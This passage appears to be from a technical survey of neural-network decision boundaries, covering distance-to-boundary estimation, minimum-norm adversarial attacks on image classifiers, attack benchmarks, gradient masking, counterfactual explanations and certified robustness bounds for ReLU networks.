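The search can estimate the distance to the boundary well even when its direction is imperfect. If the boundary is flat and the search direction is off by an angle α, the crossing is 1/cos α times as far away as the closest point, so an error of 19° adds only 6% to the distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the angle tends to grow with distance from the boundary and concluded that the gradient direction is "not so reliable". This is compatible with their result for distance, because moderate errors in the angle have little effect on the distance.

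These angular errors have a larger effect on the flip point itself. In the same flat example, a 19° error places the crossing about 35% of the shortest distance away from the closest flip point. The estimated change would be nearly the right size but could alter the input in a noticeably different way. A full solve is therefore more useful for finding which parts of a photograph, or which entries in a loan application, would have to change than for finding only the distance to the boundary.

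For 7% of the images, the line left the set of valid images before it reached the boundary. The linear classifier with the bound b ≥ 0.5 has the same problem. Starting at (2, 1), the line reaches the bound at (1.625, 0.5), where g is still 1.875, although there is a permitted flip point at (1, 0.5). A constrained solver can turn and follow the bound. For the photographs where the line failed, the gradient was probably a poor guide, and the pixel limits may not be the real cause. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's solvers found valid flip points without ever needing to enforce those limits, so there was a valid flip point in some other direction. Holding pixels at black or white while continuing along the line might therefore not help much.

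Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error*, give conditions under which the search is guaranteed to be close. They assume that g is smooth, that the boundary is closed and bounded, and that the gradient is nowhere zero near it. Let d be the true distance and T the distance along the gradient. For every input close enough to the boundary,

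d ≤ T ≤ ρd, where ρ = 2 cos α.

Here α is a limit on the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at the closest flip point, and ρ lies between √2 and 2. One choice gives ρ ≈ 1.461. With this choice, "close enough" includes every distance up to about

0.135 × m / M,

where m is the smallest length of the gradient near the boundary and M is the largest size of the matrix of second derivatives there. For a linear classifier M is zero, so the guarantee holds at any distance. The more sharply the gradient can change relative to its length, the smaller the guaranteed zone.

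If an input is known to lie in this zone, then T/1.461 is a lower bound on its distance to the boundary. But m and M are extremes over a whole region and are hard to calculate for a network. Brau and colleagues estimated the width of the zone by experiment and checked that strong attacks found no adversarial example closer than the resulting bound, which supports the bound but does not prove it. Their theory ignores limits on pixel values, so it does not cover lines that leave the set of valid images.

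The average ratio of 1.06 considerably weakens the case for a full solve when only the distance matters. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) used full solves to measure distances for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took about 8.9 million constrained solves for each data set and 240 processor cores. They chose this method partly because the ships-and-planes study had suggested that the first-order estimate was much too short. That is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but the same study offers the line search as an alternative that takes little computation.

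A full solve isn't always more accurate than a gradient-based method. On ten of the image networks in the 2024 thesis, repeating the first-order step and recomputing the gradient each time found closer boundary points on average than a general-purpose constrained solver did, provided the steps were shortened.

The ratio has two weaknesses as evidence. It is an average, so it can be close to 1 even if the line is much too long for a few images. It is also measured against the closest flip point found, and the solvers and the line search start in roughly the same direction, so both can miss the same closer point. In the two-neuron network from the first section, both methods go from 0.5 to the same wrong flip point, which gives a ratio of 1.00.

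A practical compromise is to run the line search on every image and the full solver only on those where the search fails or the content of the change matters. The solver can also use the point where the line crosses the boundary as a second starting point, and the distance it finds should not exceed the distance to that point.

### An attack with a fixed radius

Distance-limited attacks use the gradient for a different purpose. Following earlier work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched within a distance of 0.5 of a ship for the image that the network would most strongly classify as a plane. In symbols, the attack solves

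minimise loss(x′, "plane") subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 0.5,

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax score for "plane". For one ship, it returned an image at a distance of 0.494. The closest flip point was at 0.178.

The attack went so far because the loss keeps falling after the label has changed, as the classifier becomes more certain of the other class. In the linear example, an attack on (2, 1) with radius 2 crosses the boundary at distance 1 and continues to (0.8, −0.6), on the edge of the permitted circle, where g = −5. The distance of 0.494 therefore mostly reflects the chosen radius of 0.5.

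Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the attack underestimates how vulnerable the network is. This is true if 0.494 is taken as the smallest change that fools the network, but the attack is not designed to find the smallest change. Its direction was only 12.7° from that of the closest flip point. If the boundary were flat, the line to the attack's image would cross it at a distance of about 0.182, close to the closest flip point's 0.178. They confirm that the line crosses the boundary well before 0.494. Bisecting this line would have removed most of the difference with very little computation.

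Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so an attack with radius 0.5 cannot succeed there unless the solver missed a much closer flip point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe this attack as having no feasible solution. Strictly, the minimisation above always has a feasible solution, since x itself satisfies the distance limit, but no image within the limit has the other label. The failure would show only that the attack found no adversarial example within 0.5, not that the boundary is more than four times as far away.

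An attack with a fixed radius tests whether a change of at most ε can alter the prediction. This may be enough for someone who already knows how large a change an attacker could make. A successful attack proves that such a change exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence that none does, because the attack is also a local search and may miss an adversarial example.

The closest distance answers this question for every radius at once. With the distances d(x) for a whole data set, one can calculate the share of images that resist all changes up to ε:

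ρ(ε) = share of images that are correctly classified and have d(x) > ε.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting this whole curve, which they estimate with minimum-norm attacks. Comparing two networks at a single radius can be misleading because their curves may cross. Suppose one network's boundary is 0.6 from every image, while another's is 0.3 from half the images and 1.5 from the rest. The first network resists changes to all its images at a radius of 0.5 but to none at a radius of 1, while the second resists changes to half its images at both radii.

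The ranking of real networks also changes with the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius, 17 networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the ranking by Euclidean distance. On ImageNet, where they measured distance as the largest change in any pixel, all ten networks moved by at least two places.

One can also search for the shortest distance by repeating a distance-limited attack with different radii. If the attack succeeds at 0.5, one tries 0.25, and so on, halving the remaining interval each time. Seven further attacks would narrow the distance to within 0.004, assuming that none of them misses an adversarial example. But Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that one attack takes about as long as computing the closest flip point, so computing the distance directly is much faster.

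### Lines between images

Searching along lines can also reveal something about the shape of the regions. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary evaluated the network at closely spaced points on straight lines between pairs of images,

(1 − α)x₁ + αx₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

They chose the spacing using a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change. If g has positive values v₁ and v₂ at two neighbouring points, it needs a distance of at least (v₁ + v₂)/L to fall to zero and rise again, so a smaller spacing rules out a missed crossing. Most of the lines they plotted had one crossing between two images far from the boundary. Lines with several crossings were more common among test images than among training images.

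Lines between pairs of flip points test whether the boundary is flat. If it were flat, both classes would score ½ all along each line, but the scores on these lines deviated from ½. If the boundary always curved in the same direction, each line would lie entirely on one side of it, but some lines passed through both regions. The boundary therefore bends in more than one direction, as others have since measured on residual networks. But these lines can be much longer than the distance from an image to its closest flip point, so they do not show how curved the boundary is at the scale that matters for the line search.

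Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also plotted the softmax score along lines from images to their closest flip points and took the shapes of these curves as evidence that the boundary is far from linear. The plots don't support that conclusion, because they show only how the score changes on the way to the boundary. The score erf(u/5), for example, traces a curve along such a line even though its boundary is straight. Determining how the boundary curves requires other points on it.

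To study the ship region as a whole, they drew lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set. On 89% of these lines, the network predicted "ship" all the way. The least connected ship had 220 such lines, and a path of one or more such lines connected every pair of ships.

The remaining 11% are good evidence against a flat boundary. A flat boundary would make the ship region convex, so every straight line between two of its points would stay inside. The paths also show that all the correctly classified test ships lie in one connected piece of the region. The region may have other pieces that contain none of these ships, for example around planes that the network mistakes for ships. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary allow for this when they write of a connected "sub-region".

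The paper goes further and concludes that the ship region is star-shaped, meaning that it has a centre from which a straight line to any other point of the region stays inside. Its figures do not establish this. In a disc with a small hole in the middle, most lines between points miss the hole, and a path of several lines can go around it. But the disc is not star-shaped, because the hole blocks the line from any possible centre to some points on the far side. A single image with unbroken lines to all the ships would be better evidence, but the paper reports no such image. Even that would cover only the test ships, not every point in the region.

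The region on one side of a flat boundary is star-shaped, so a star shape would not make linear approximations inadequate either, contrary to what Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest. Points in a connected region can also be close to its boundary. Straight lines from a point beside the hole in the disc can reach most of the region without leaving it, but a tiny step towards the hole takes the point outside.

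## Adversarial-example searches that minimise the change

A distance-limited attack fixes how far an image may move. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change δ that alters the classification, which is almost the same task as finding the closest flip point. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attack algorithms, write the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) and l ≤ x + δ ≤ u,

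where label(x) is the predicted class. The constraint asks for a different label where the flip-point problem asks for a tie. Taken literally, this has the same flaw as the closest counterfactual, because some other solution is always slightly closer. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the flaw by requiring only that some other class score at least as high as the correct one. Ties then count, and for a correctly classified image the solution is the closest flip point over all rivals. In practice, attacks usually stop just across the boundary. Bisecting the line back to x turns such an answer into a flip point that is slightly closer.

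The choice of starting label can matter more. Robustness tests usually measure the change from the correct label, so an image that the network already misclassifies has distance zero. Flip-point searches start from the predicted class. For the 8 that the digit network misclassified as a 3, this gives a distance of 0.16 to the boundary with the correct class, where such a robustness test would give zero.

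The predicted label changes abruptly, so its gradient can't guide a search. Attacks differ mainly in what they use in place of the label.

### Penalties and the KKT multiplier

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty, the loss for a chosen wrong class. They minimised a weighted sum of the distance and this penalty using box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients and keeps each pixel within its range. The image hardly moves and keeps its label if the penalty has too little weight, and goes far past the boundary if it has too much, so they repeated the search with different weights.

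Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2017) used the logits in the penalty instead of the softmax loss. For an attack that accepts any wrong class, they solve

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·max(g(x + δ), 0),

where g is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The penalty is zero once the label has changed, so the search gains nothing by going further. Replacing 0 with a negative number makes it continue to a more confident mistake. Each pixel is written as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the search over w needs no bounds. An outer loop raises c if the attack fails and lowers it if the attack succeeds.

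To see what c does, consider the penalty without the maximum:

J(δ) = ½‖δ‖² + c·g(x + δ)

At a stationary point the derivative is zero. With p = x + δ, this means

p − x + c∇g(p) = 0,

which is the first KKT equation with c in place of the multiplier λ. If p also lies on the boundary, then g(p) = 0 and both equations hold. The search over c is therefore a search for the KKT multiplier. The scaling depends on the penalty: without the factor ½ on the distance, λ is c/2. It is also c/2 if the distance keeps its ½ and the penalty is the two-class loss c·ln(1 + exp(g)), because the softmax score at a tie is ½.

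For the linear classifier g(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5 and the input (2, 1), J with weight c has its minimum at δ = −c(3, 4), where g = 5 − 25c. Setting c = 0.2 makes g zero and gives the closest flip point, (1.4, 0.2). The minimum falls short of the decision boundary if c is smaller and beyond it if c is larger.

On a curved boundary there may be no such weight. Take the parabola g(a, b) = b − a² and the input (0, 1.5), whose closest flip points are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), both with λ = 0.5. Here

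J = (½ − c)a² + ½(b − 1.5)² + cb.

For c below 0.5, the minimum is at (0, 1.5 − c), where g is greater than 1. For c above 0.5, J has no minimum, because it falls without limit as |a| grows. At exactly 0.5, every point with b = 1 is a minimum, and a search from the input stops at the nearest of them, (0, 1), where g = 1. So no value of c leads the search to (1, 1) or (−1, 1), although both satisfy the KKT conditions.

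This is because the closest flip point only has to be closer to the input than other points on the boundary. A minimum of J must also have a lower value of J than points on either side of the boundary, and the closest flip point may not meet this condition if g falls faster and faster along the way. This cannot happen if g is convex, because J is then convex too. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their method would be exact for convex losses but only approximate for neural networks.

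The maximum in Carlini and Wagner's objective fixes the problem in this example. Beyond the boundary only the distance term remains, and minimising it moves the search back to the boundary, so (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are the minima for every c above 0.5. However, the maximum also creates a kink in the objective at the boundary. Gradient steps jump back and forth across the kink, and a larger c makes the jumps longer, which is a reason to look for a small c that still works. A search that starts exactly at a = 0 also needs a small random shift, as the homotopy did on the same parabola.

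An augmented Lagrangian avoids both the kink and the separate runs for each weight. It adds ½ρg² to the Lagrangian. In the example, this makes (1, 1) a strict local minimum at λ = 0.5 for any positive ρ. After each round, the method adds ρg to λ, so λ rises while the label is unchanged and falls once the image has crossed the boundary. The attack ALMA (Rony and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach.

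A penalty method can also fail to find an adversarial example, because the point that minimises its objective may still have the original label. Liang and colleagues list this as a general weakness of such methods.

### Repeated linearisation

DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, has no weight to tune. It applies the formula for a linear classifier again and again:

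xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (g(xₖ) / ‖∇g(xₖ)‖²) ∇g(xₖ)

With several classes, DeepFool calculates the linearised distance to the boundary with each other class at every step and moves towards the nearest boundary. It stops when the label changes, after adding a small overshoot. The length of the first step is the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, and later steps correct this estimate if the image has not yet crossed.

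DeepFool computes each step from the current point without using the original input, so it ends near the boundary but not necessarily near the closest point on it. From the input (0.5, 1.5), its first step towards the parabola lands at (1.125, 0.875). That point already has the other label, so DeepFool stops there, at a distance of 0.88 from the input. The closest flip point is (1.107, 1.226), at a distance of 0.67.

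FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack of Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein (2020), also replaces the boundary by a flat approximation at the current point, but it projects the original input onto it as well. In the example, the flat approximation at (1.125, 0.875) is

−2.25a + b = −1.266,

and the nearest point on it to (0.5, 1.5) is (1.109, 1.229). Its distance from the input is within 0.0002 of the shortest. If repeating this projection no longer moves the point, then the point lies on the boundary and its displacement from x is parallel to the gradient there, so both KKT equations hold. FAB actually moves to a mixture of this projection and the projection of the current point, which makes the search more stable. Once it has crossed the boundary, it also goes part of the way back towards x before the next step. Its projections respect the limits on pixel values.

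### Adjusting the radius

DDN (Rony and colleagues, 2019) sets the direction and the length of the change separately. It moves the image a set distance in the direction of the gradient, regardless of the gradient's size, then rescales the total change to a radius r. If the label has changed, r shrinks by a few per cent; otherwise it grows by the same proportion.

For the parabola and the input (0, 1.5), a circle of radius 1.5 around the input passes through the misleading point (0, 0). Moving sideways along this circle lowers g, so the label changes and the radius shrinks. The radius can shrink to about 1.12, where the circle just touches the parabola at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). DDN then crosses the parabola repeatedly near one of these points and returns the closest image with a changed label, so it finds the right point without a penalty weight.

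FMN (Pintor and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other norms and shrinks the adjustments over time. A fourth kind of attack, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image with another label and moves along the boundary towards x.

### Do attacks look for the closest point?

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* states that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who developed DeepFool, and others "do not attempt to find the closest point on the decision boundaries". This is true of distance-limited attacks, such as one that changed an image of a ship by a distance of 0.494 when the closest flip point was 0.178 away. It is wrong about minimum-norm attacks, including DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define robustness by the smallest change that alters the label, and DeepFool approximates that change. The searches of Szegedy and colleagues and of Carlini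 and Wagner also minimise the distance explicitly.

DeepFool often misses the closest point, so the complaint is partly fair as a criticism of its results. But the experiment on ships and planes compared flip points only with a distance-limited attack. It provides no evidence that general-purpose solvers find closer boundary points than a good minimum-norm attack does. Both are local searches and can miss the closest point.

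A clearer advantage of constrained solvers is that they measure how closely a solution satisfies the constraints and the KKT conditions. Liang and colleagues criticise standard attacks for lacking this check, and their own method uses a constrained solver, PyGRANSO. They recorded when FAB and a distance-limited attack reached their best results on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a 100-class version of ImageNet. The default step limits mostly stopped the attacks too early, and even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were sometimes too low.

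### A homotopy over the number of changed pixels

Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, also change a problem gradually, but they leave the network as it is. Their aim is to alter few pixels, each by no more than a limit ε. In outline, they solve

minimise loss(x + δ, target class) + λ‖δ‖₀ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in δ. This λ is a chosen penalty weight, not a KKT multiplier.

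The number of nonzero entries in δ has no useful gradient, so the algorithm alternates between taking a gradient step of size η on the loss and setting to zero every entry of δ with magnitude below √(2λη). With η = 1 and λ = 0.02, it keeps only changes of at least 0.2. Lowering λ to 0.005 halves this threshold to 0.1 and lets more pixels change.

The algorithm first searches for a suitable starting value of λ. If the resulting attack fails, it repeatedly lowers λ by a fixed factor and continues from the current δ until the image has the target label. When the average change per altered pixel is still small compared with ε, it tries again to perturb the image before lowering λ.

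Like the network homotopy, the sparse attack starts each solve from the last solution. The network homotopy always minimises the distance to x but changes the classifier, so its intermediate flip points belong to other networks. In the sparse attack, every intermediate image is an input to the trained network, but it usually still has its original label. The search stops at the first success, which might not change the fewest possible pixels, and it does not minimise Euclidean distance.

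### How much the distances differ

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, with each forward or backward pass counting as one query. They ran distance-limited attacks at up to ten radii within the same 2,000 queries, doubling or halving the radius until the outcome changed and then bisecting.

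For each image, the reference is the shortest distance that any of the attacks found. Let ε₀ be the longest of these reference distances. If the network classifies all the images correctly, an attack's score is

(ε₀ − its average distance) / (ε₀ − average reference distance),

where failures and distances above ε₀ count as ε₀. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the reference on every image. But a score of 98% does not mean that its distances were 2% too long. If ε₀ is 1 and the average reference distance is 0.2, the attack's average is 0.216, which is 8% too long.

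The table gives Euclidean scores on three of the CIFAR-10 networks, with one implementation of each attack. APGDₜ is a distance-limited attack that targets several wrong classes in turn.

| Attack | Undefended | Trained to resist attacks | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 98.9% | 98.4% | 37.6% |
| APGDₜ | 98.9% | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| FMN | 97.6% | 96.4% | 83.7% |
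| FAB | 96.8% | 93.6% | 1.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |

On the first two networks, all the attacks except DeepFool come fairly close to the reference. DeepFool uses far fewer queries, about 28 per image on the undefended network, compared with nearly 2,000 for DDN.

APGDₜ's strong results also qualify the conclusion from the ships and planes that repeating a distance-limited attack at many radii is wasteful. Short attacks at ten radii can evidently do as well as one long minimum-norm search with the same number of queries.

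The third network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The set of activations it keeps can change abruptly with the input, so the local gradient poorly predicts the network's behaviour farther away. FAB and DeepFool still changed the label of more than 90% of the images on this network, but at distances so large that they scored almost nothing. Their step length is |g| / ‖∇g‖, so they can step far beyond the boundary when the gradient is misleadingly small. DDN and FMN set the step length independently of the gradient's size, which probably explains much of their advantage.

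Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet with Euclidean distance, one version of APGD averaged 95.9%, while the original averaged 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses the softmax loss, while the better version uses differences between logits. In another library, five random restarts used up the queries before the attack could try smaller radii.

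Scores for attacks that mostly fail are less reliable. One faulty implementation made a single forward pass per image on the undefended network and succeeded only on the 5.2% of images that the network presumably already misclassified. Its score should be zero, but the benchmark lists 66.2%. This should not affect the order of the attacks in the table, because each of them changed the label of more than 90% of the images on all three networks.

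No attack matched the reference everywhere, so combining several should give shorter distances. Scionis and colleagues tested this in 2026 with seven minimum-norm solvers on 30 networks, using 1,000 images per network. They used 17 of the networks to choose the combinations that gain the most per query and the other 13 to test them. For Euclidean distance, the 4,000-query combination contains ALMA and a minimum-norm version of APGD. ALMA is a primal-dual method that also updates the multiplier during the search. DDN and FMN do well alone but are not in the combination, because an attack adds nothing if the others already find equally close points.

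They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tests one radius at a time. For Euclidean distance, the combination with 4,000 queries scored at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test networks. AutoAttack does not return shortest distances, so its scores were interpolated between ten radii, but the difference also appears at a single radius. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified at a radius of 3, while the combination left 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 queries per image there, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

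Both benchmarks compare an attack with the best result of other attacks. If every search misses a closer boundary point, the reference distance is too large, and this does not show in the scores. Detecting the error requires exact distances, which researchers can compute for small ReLU networks.

### When vanishing gradients look like robustness

A failed attack can mean that the boundary is far away or that the search had no useful gradient. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* shows how the second case distorts a measurement. The study estimates what share of a region lies within a small distance ε of the boundary. It draws 100,000 random points and applies the fast gradient sign method to each, which moves every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

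x′ = x + ε·sign(∇loss(x))

If the label changes, the point counts as close to the boundary. If the computed gradient is exactly zero, then x′ = x and the point counts as far away, even if the boundary is close. The measured share of close points is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Because of the zero gradients in overtrained networks, the main measurements exclude regions far from the training data.

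The study measures the size of the boundary, but in a robustness test the same error would make a network look more robust than it is. Suppose we multiply all of a network's logits by 200. Every prediction and every flip point stays the same. An image with a logit difference of 1 now has a difference of 200, and in single-precision arithmetic exp(−200) rounds to zero. The softmax scores are then exactly 1 and 0, and the usual formula for the gradient of the loss gives zero. The fast gradient sign method returns the image unchanged at every radius, so the network seems robust. An attack on the logit difference still works, because multiplying the logits by 200 lengthens ∇g without changing its direction.

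A better loss does not fix all such problems. Saturated neurons inside the network can shrink ∇g, and FAB and DeepFool failed on the network with obfuscated gradients even though both use logits. Scionis and colleagues warn that their combinations contain only gradient-based attacks and do not faithfully test defences that hide gradients. A simple check is to remove the limit on distance. A working attack should then succeed on every image, because any image with another predicted label is a valid answer. Cinà and colleagues therefore report attack success rates without a distance limit. The check is not sufficient, though, because some versions of DeepFool and FAB passed it, or nearly did, on the network with obfuscated gradients while greatly overstating the distances.

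### Explaining a prediction

*Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest input with a chosen label, which is also a minimum-norm attack targeting that label. An attacker needs only a change that works and preferably goes unnoticed, while someone who wants to understand a prediction also cares what changed.

In an example from Bouchet and Vidal, ResNet18, a standard image network, correctly classified a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 88% confidence. They then changed each of the photograph's 150,528 input values by at most 0.01. The picture looked the same, but the network classified it as a crane with nearly 100% confidence. Such high confidence means the altered image is well past the decision boundary, so a smaller change would also have caused the misclassification.

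The change accurately describes what this network responds to, and an engineer can conclude from it that the network is fragile. But it explains poorly why the network classified the image as a dog. It consists of tiny adjustments all over the image, so it doesn't single out an ear, snout or patch of fur. It also doesn't show what would make the animal look more like a crane. Sparse attacks don't necessarily solve this, since the few pixels they alter may not form a recognisable feature either.

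The nearest rival class and the distance to the boundary can be informative even when the change is not, as they were for the misread digits. The change is easier to interpret in a loan record, where each input has a meaning.

Attacks can also help explain a model's prediction. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, generate points near a record by adding random noise to it. They attack each of these points until its label changes, then attack the result until the label changes back. This gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary. They then fit a logistic regression to all the pairs. It approximates the boundary by a flat surface, and its coefficients show how much each feature matters there.

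If the boundary is nearly flat around the closest flip point p, these coefficients are roughly proportional to ∇g(p). With Euclidean distance, and if no bounds or other constraints affect the solution, the first KKT equation implies that the displacement from x to p is parallel to the same gradient. Both methods should therefore rank the features in the same order. Using many pairs makes the ranking less dependent on any one search, but the flat approximation fails if the pairs lie on parts of the boundary with different orientations.

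Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on six data sets, including the credit-default, Adult and breast-cancer data, with three types of network. In 16 of the 18 combinations, ABLE reproduced the network's local predictions better than LIME and three of its variants, which fit a simple model to random points around the record being explained. ABLE's explanations were the most stable in 12 of the combinations. The advantage makes sense for records far from the boundary, where nearly all random points have the same label and so contain little information about what would change it.

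## Proving the distance for ReLU networks

A computed flip point gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Proving that it is the closest requires a certified lower bound, a distance within which no flip point exists. ReLU networks allow such proofs because they are piecewise linear, but the number of pieces can be enormous.

### How hard the problem is

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A proposed input is quick to check with one pass through the network. But no known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists.

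The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not s", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

y = 1 − relu(1 − (p + q + (1 − s))),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula has a solution exactly when every clause's y can be 1 at the same time.

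Each input p must also be 0 or 1, but the published proof does not ensure this. It requires relu(ε − p) + relu(p − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, and p = ½ satisfies this condition because the sum there is 0. An easy fix is to require relu(½ − p) + relu(p − ½) to equal ½ instead. For p between 0 and 1, this sum is |p − ½|, which equals ½ only at 0 and 1.

The same construction works for flip points. With m clauses and k inputs between 0 and 1, let

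g = (m − y₁ − … − y_m) + (½ − |p₁ − ½|) + … + (½ − |p_k − ½|).

No bracket is negative, so g is zero only where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. We measure distance by the largest change in any input. The formula then has a solution exactly when a flip point lies within ½ of the point where every input is ½.

Approximating the distance is also hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the input. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true distance for every network of n neurons, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

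Both theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy. Even networks that encode 3-SAT formulas can be easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 100 such networks, built from random formulas of up to 100 variables. Four of the competing programs solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

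### Linear regions

A ReLU neuron passes on its weighted sum when the sum is positive (active) and outputs zero when it is negative (inactive). If we fix which neurons are active, the logits become linear functions of the input. The inputs that produce a given pattern of active and inactive neurons satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Crossing a side switches a neuron on or off.

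Within one region, g and all the constraints are linear, so finding the closest flip point is a convex problem. A standard solver either finds the global minimum or proves that the region contains no flip point. The nearest solution over all regions is the closest flip point of the network.

The two-neuron network, g(x) = 3 − relu(x) − 2·relu(−x), has two regions:

| Region | g | Flip point | Distance from 0.5 |
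|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | 3 − x | 3 | 2.5 |
| x ≤ 0 | 3 + 2x | −1.5 | 2.0 |

The regions cover the whole line, so the exact distance is 2.0, not the 2.5 that a downhill search returns.

With n neurons there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of states. Katz and colleagues tested their method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. Most of these never occur because the networks have only five inputs, but a practical method must still rule out many regions at once.

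### A binary variable for each neuron

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express each neuron's state as a binary variable. Let u be the neuron's sum, y = relu(u) its output, and L and U bounds with L ≤ u ≤ U. If L is negative and U positive, the neuron becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ u, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ u − L(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

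When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give y = u, and the first then requires u ≥ 0. When a = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second requires u ≤ 0. In each case, the remaining inequality has no effect.

The whole flip-point problem is then to minimise ‖p − x‖ subject to:

- y₀ = p, with every input within its permitted range
- uᵢ = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for each hidden layer i
- the four inequalities above for each neuron
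- f = Wy + b for the logits, where y is the output of the last hidden layer
- f_c = f_r, and f_k ≤ f_c for every other class k

The constraints are all linear. The objective is also linear if distance is measured by the sum of the changes or by the largest change, and quadratic if distance is Euclidean.

Solvers split the problem on the values of a using branch-and-bound, the method also used for the categories in credit records. Discarding branches was unsafe for those categories because a local solver could overestimate the shortest distance in a branch. Here each relaxed problem is convex, so the solver finds its true minimum and can discard branches safely.

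The number of binary variables depends on the bounds. If L is at least zero, the neuron is always active and y = u. If U is at most zero, it is always inactive and y = 0. Neither case needs a binary variable. In the two-neuron network, restricting the search to within 0.5 of the input leaves p between 0 and 1, so both neurons' states are fixed and g is 3 − p. Within 2.5, both sums can take either sign, so both binary variables are needed. Finding a nearby flip point by local search therefore makes the proof easier, because it limits the distance the exact solver has to search.

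The quickest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which pushes the range of each input through the network layer by layer. Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes longer, so Tjeng and colleagues use it only for neurons whose state can't be determined by interval arithmetic. On a digit-recognition network with 4,804 neurons, limiting the change in each pixel to 0.1 left an average of only 121 neurons undecided. When they ignored this limit while computing the bounds, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation.

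Network size alone predicts difficulty poorly. A second network with the same architecture, but trained differently, had 546 undecided neurons and took 136 seconds per image.

### Lower bounds without splitting

A certified lower bound does not require solving the full program. It is enough to show that g stays positive for every input within some distance r. For the two-neuron network and r above 0.5, interval arithmetic gives largest neuron outputs of r + 0.5 and r − 0.5. Therefore

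g ≥ 3 − (r + 0.5) − 2(r − 0.5) = 3.5 − 3r,

which is positive up to r = 1.17. The bound falls well short of 2.0 because it assumes that both neurons reach their largest outputs together, although they do so at opposite ends of the interval.

Letting a vary between 0 and 1 gives a better bound. The four inequalities then confine (u, y) to a triangle whose upper edge is

y ≤ U(u − L) / (U − L).

Substituting this edge for both neurons leaves a linear function of p, so its minimum is at one end of the interval. The function equals 2.5 − r at the right end and 4 − 2r at the left. Both values are positive for every r below 2, so the relaxation certifies the exact distance of 2.0 without branching.

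The relaxation leaves no gap here because both neurons only lower g, and the upper edge is exact at the ends of the interval. With several layers and weights of both signs, it usually does leave a gap. Weng and colleagues built a method on the same upper edge and a parallel line below it. On small networks, its bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact distances, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than an exact solver. It computed bounds for networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core.

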